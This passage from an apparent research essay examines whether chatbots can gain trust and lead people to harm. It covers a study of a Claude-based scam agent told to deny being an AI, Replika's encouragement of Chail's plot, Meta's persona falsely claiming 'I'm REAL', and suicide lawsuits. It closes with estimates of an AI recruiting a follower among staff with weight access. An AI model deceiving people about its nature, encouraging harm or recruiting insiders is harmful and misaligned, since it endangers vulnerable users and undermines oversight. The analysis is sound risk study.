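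The estimate could be too low, because a person can depend on a chatbot without writing anything that reveals it, or too high, because a warm message may be a joke or part of a story. It also covers only one product in one period, and users of companion apps are probably more attached.

### A romance scam with an AI in the scammer's place

Attachment matters to a persuader if it makes people more likely to comply. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* by simulating a romance-baiting scam, in which criminals befriend or court someone by text for weeks and then steer them into a fake investment.

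The researchers told 22 people that they were studying how people form relationships online. For seven days, each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with one person and one AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Participants thought both were human, so the experiment did not test how people respond to an AI they know is a machine.

The agent sent short messages with small typing errors, waited before replying and went offline at night. It had instructions to deny being an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

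| | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Installed the app | 46% | 18% |
| Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 3.78 | 3.31 |

The trust scores come from Greenberg (2026), *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*. The difference in trust is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in compliance is less certain. About ten people complied with one partner's request and about four with the other's. If the partners were equally persuasive, a gap at least that large would occur about 3% to 18% of the time, depending on how many people complied with both requests.

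The requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle game, while the AI asked people to try a productivity app that, according to Greenberg, it said it had made. Helping a friend test something is a better reason to install it than a recommendation. The human partners came from a university and chatted as part of their regular work. They had only six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. The AI was available for most of the day and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. Participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, so its advantage may have come largely from the time it could spend talking to them.

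Only one participant realized unprompted that a partner was an AI. Another became suspicious because the replies were so kind, asked whether the partner was an AI, and believed the denial. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one, compared with about half expected by guessing.

The conversations were friendly, not romantic, and nobody risked any money. Ten of the 32 people who began the main study withdrew. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking, and learned that the gangs leave the final request for money to senior human staff. In one division of about 300 people, 87% worked on finding victims and building trust, the part that the AI imitated. The gangs evidently think that asking for money takes a skilled person, but they may never have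 tried using an AI for it.

### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He had confided the plan to Sarai, a chatbot companion he had created on the app Replika. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) sets out the evidence.

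Chail's plan predated his use of Replika. He told a psychiatrist he had conceived it in early 2021, mainly to avenge British troops' massacre of Indians at Amritsar in 1919. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. Three days later he told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. He wrote in his journal that he had been lying to nearly everyone except Sarai.

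Sarai's replies were inconsistent. According to the prosecution, as reported by RTÉ, when Chail wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it answered "that's very wise" and said it thought he could do it. But it had also told him his purpose was to live. The day before he entered the castle grounds, it said it would never let him die, yet agreed they would be united in death.

Chail knew that he was using an AI app, and Sarai once told him it was a robot "through and through". Yet he came to believe that the app put him in contact with an angel. The psychiatrists disagreed about how far he had lost touch with reality. One, instructed by the prosecution, thought he was lonely and depressed but not psychotic. The judge accepted that he was psychotic by the day of the offence, and held that his belief about the angel was a delusion. Chail's case shows that a person can know a speaker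 is an AI and still believe it is something more.

Two psychiatrists thought the chatbot might have encouraged Chail. The judge found that Chail had formed the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill, so it was not a product of mental illness. The judge sentenced him to nine years' custody, to begin in a secure hospital.

The best evidence that Sarai changed what Chail did is his account of his surrender. He told police that while hiding in the grounds he remembered Sarai telling him that his purpose was to live, and then walked up to the officer. Hilliard accepted this account. If it is right, the chatbot helped to stop an assassination attempt that it had also encouraged.

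### Thongbue Wongbandue and "Big sis Billie"

Thongbue Wongbandue, aged 76, seems to have believed that the Meta chatbot he was talking to was a woman. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, describes his case from his family's account and the chat transcript. Wongbandue had had a stroke years earlier and had recently got lost in his own neighborhood. He exchanged messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a persona that Meta had created.

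The chat opened with a notice that an AI had generated the messages, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" remained in small type under the persona's name, near a blue check mark like those Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic. Wongbandue apparently failed to recognise the chatbot despite its label, although nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment had recognised one without a label.

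He first wrote that Billie should visit him. The persona declared romantic feelings and proposed a meeting. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it replied "I'm REAL" and later gave him an address in New York with a door code. His wife, his daughter and the police failed to keep him at home. He fell on his way to the train in March 2025 and died three days later.

The transcript supports the family's account of what the chatbot wrote. What Wongbandue believed has to be inferred from his questions and from his setting out with a suitcase, but the inference is strong. His daughter thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real, though nobody can test this. Meta declined to comment on his death. He might have fallen on any trip, but his only reason for this one was the chatbot's invitation.

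### Lawsuits over delusion and death

Recent lawsuits are the closest cases to the fear that a chatbot could lead people into harm even when they know it is a machine, but most of their claims about cause are allegations. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*, reports on a lawsuit over an Alabama woman's death by suicide in 2025. The suit alleges that ChatGPT stoked her religious delusions and encouraged her to take her life. The article's title quotes the chatbot's alleged reassurance to her.

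ChatGPT is openly a chatbot, so she probably knew she was using one. She may still have believed, as Chail did, that something greater was speaking through it. The word "stoked" leaves open whether the delusions began before the conversations. A court would also have to consider whether she had already thought of suicide.

Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes another suit, brought by a man who already had bipolar disorder when he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT. He alleges that, because OpenAI had not built in adequate safeguards, ChatGPT drove him deeper into the delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. If he is right, the chatbot may have removed a chance for someone to question his beliefs.

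A third suit suggests that people who aren't already ill can also come to harm. According to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, a North Carolina couple allege that Gemini, on a school-issued laptop, drew their "once-healthy" 13-year-old daughter into an obsession and coached her in planning suicide. The description of her health is the parents' own, and parents don't always know that a child is in distress, particularly if she confides in a machine instead of them.

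In October 2026 the legal organisation Tech Justice Law announced three new suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. These are one side's claims, and lawyers choose the cases and chat messages that best support them. Full transcripts would show what else the chatbots wrote, including any advice to seek help.

### Illness, isolation and existing plans

Trust in a chatbot and harm can occur together even if the chatbot has no effect. A person who is becoming psychotic may find meaning in its replies, but would have been in danger without it. A lonely person may turn to a chatbot because nobody else is there, and come to harm for the same reason.

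Using a chatbot may also contribute to isolation. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed people twice and found that sustained AI companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The study measured contact with a single question about time spent with others in person, and people may have kept using a companion because they were already withdrawing. But the experiment by Shi and colleagues gives some evidence that personal conversations with an AI make people less inclined to turn to a human.

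Some of these users had people who cared about them. Wongbandue's family spent a day trying to stop him. Cole (2026), in *'Tell Everyone:' A Man Died by Suicide After Talking to ChatGPT*, reports on Austin Gordon, who died at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT and left friends and family who loved him. Lofland and Stark found that a close relationship outside the group could prevent a conversion. But a chatbot conversation is easier to hide than membership of a group, so relatives may not learn there is anything to oppose until it is too late.

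The evidence that a chatbot changed the outcome is strongest for Wongbandue, because the chatbot made up the meeting he set out for. But he seems to have thought it was human. Chail knew he was using an AI, but he had the plan and the weapon before he started using it. Neither man's case establishes that a chatbot led someone who knew it was a machine to harm they would otherwise have avoided, which is what the lawsuits allege.

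Counting cases can't show how often this happens. The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion chatbot users would die by suicide in a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many would have used one in their last weeks. If chatbots raised the rate by 1%, they would cause about 900 more deaths, which no one could distinguish from the rest using news reports and court filings. A 1% reduction would be just as hard to see. To find the effect, researchers would have to compare similar people with different amounts or kinds of chatbot use.

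### Finding a follower and reaching a chosen person

Chail confided his deepest secret to a chatbot that had no body and had told him it was a robot. A developer therefore can't argue that people will confide only in humans, or that they will always disregard a machine's encouragement or discouragement. Wongbandue's case shows that a chatbot without a body can get someone to leave home against his family's wishes, but that chatbot presented itself as human.

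These cases are much weaker evidence that an AI could control a person of its choosing. The users came to the chatbots, and nothing suggests that any of the chatbots chose them or had a plan. Sarai supported whatever Chail seemed to want at the time, including his death and his survival. A persuader with its own goal would have to keep pushing for it even when the user wanted something else, and might lose the trust that comes from agreeing.

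Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 10,000 would do something grave because a trusted chatbot urged it. A service with 800 million users would have 80,000 such people. But if 500 employees had access to a model's weights and were as receptive as users in general, the chance that the group included at least one such person would be only about 5%. An AI could look for followers among the people who already confide in it, but it could not count on this kind of trust if it needed one of those employees in particular.
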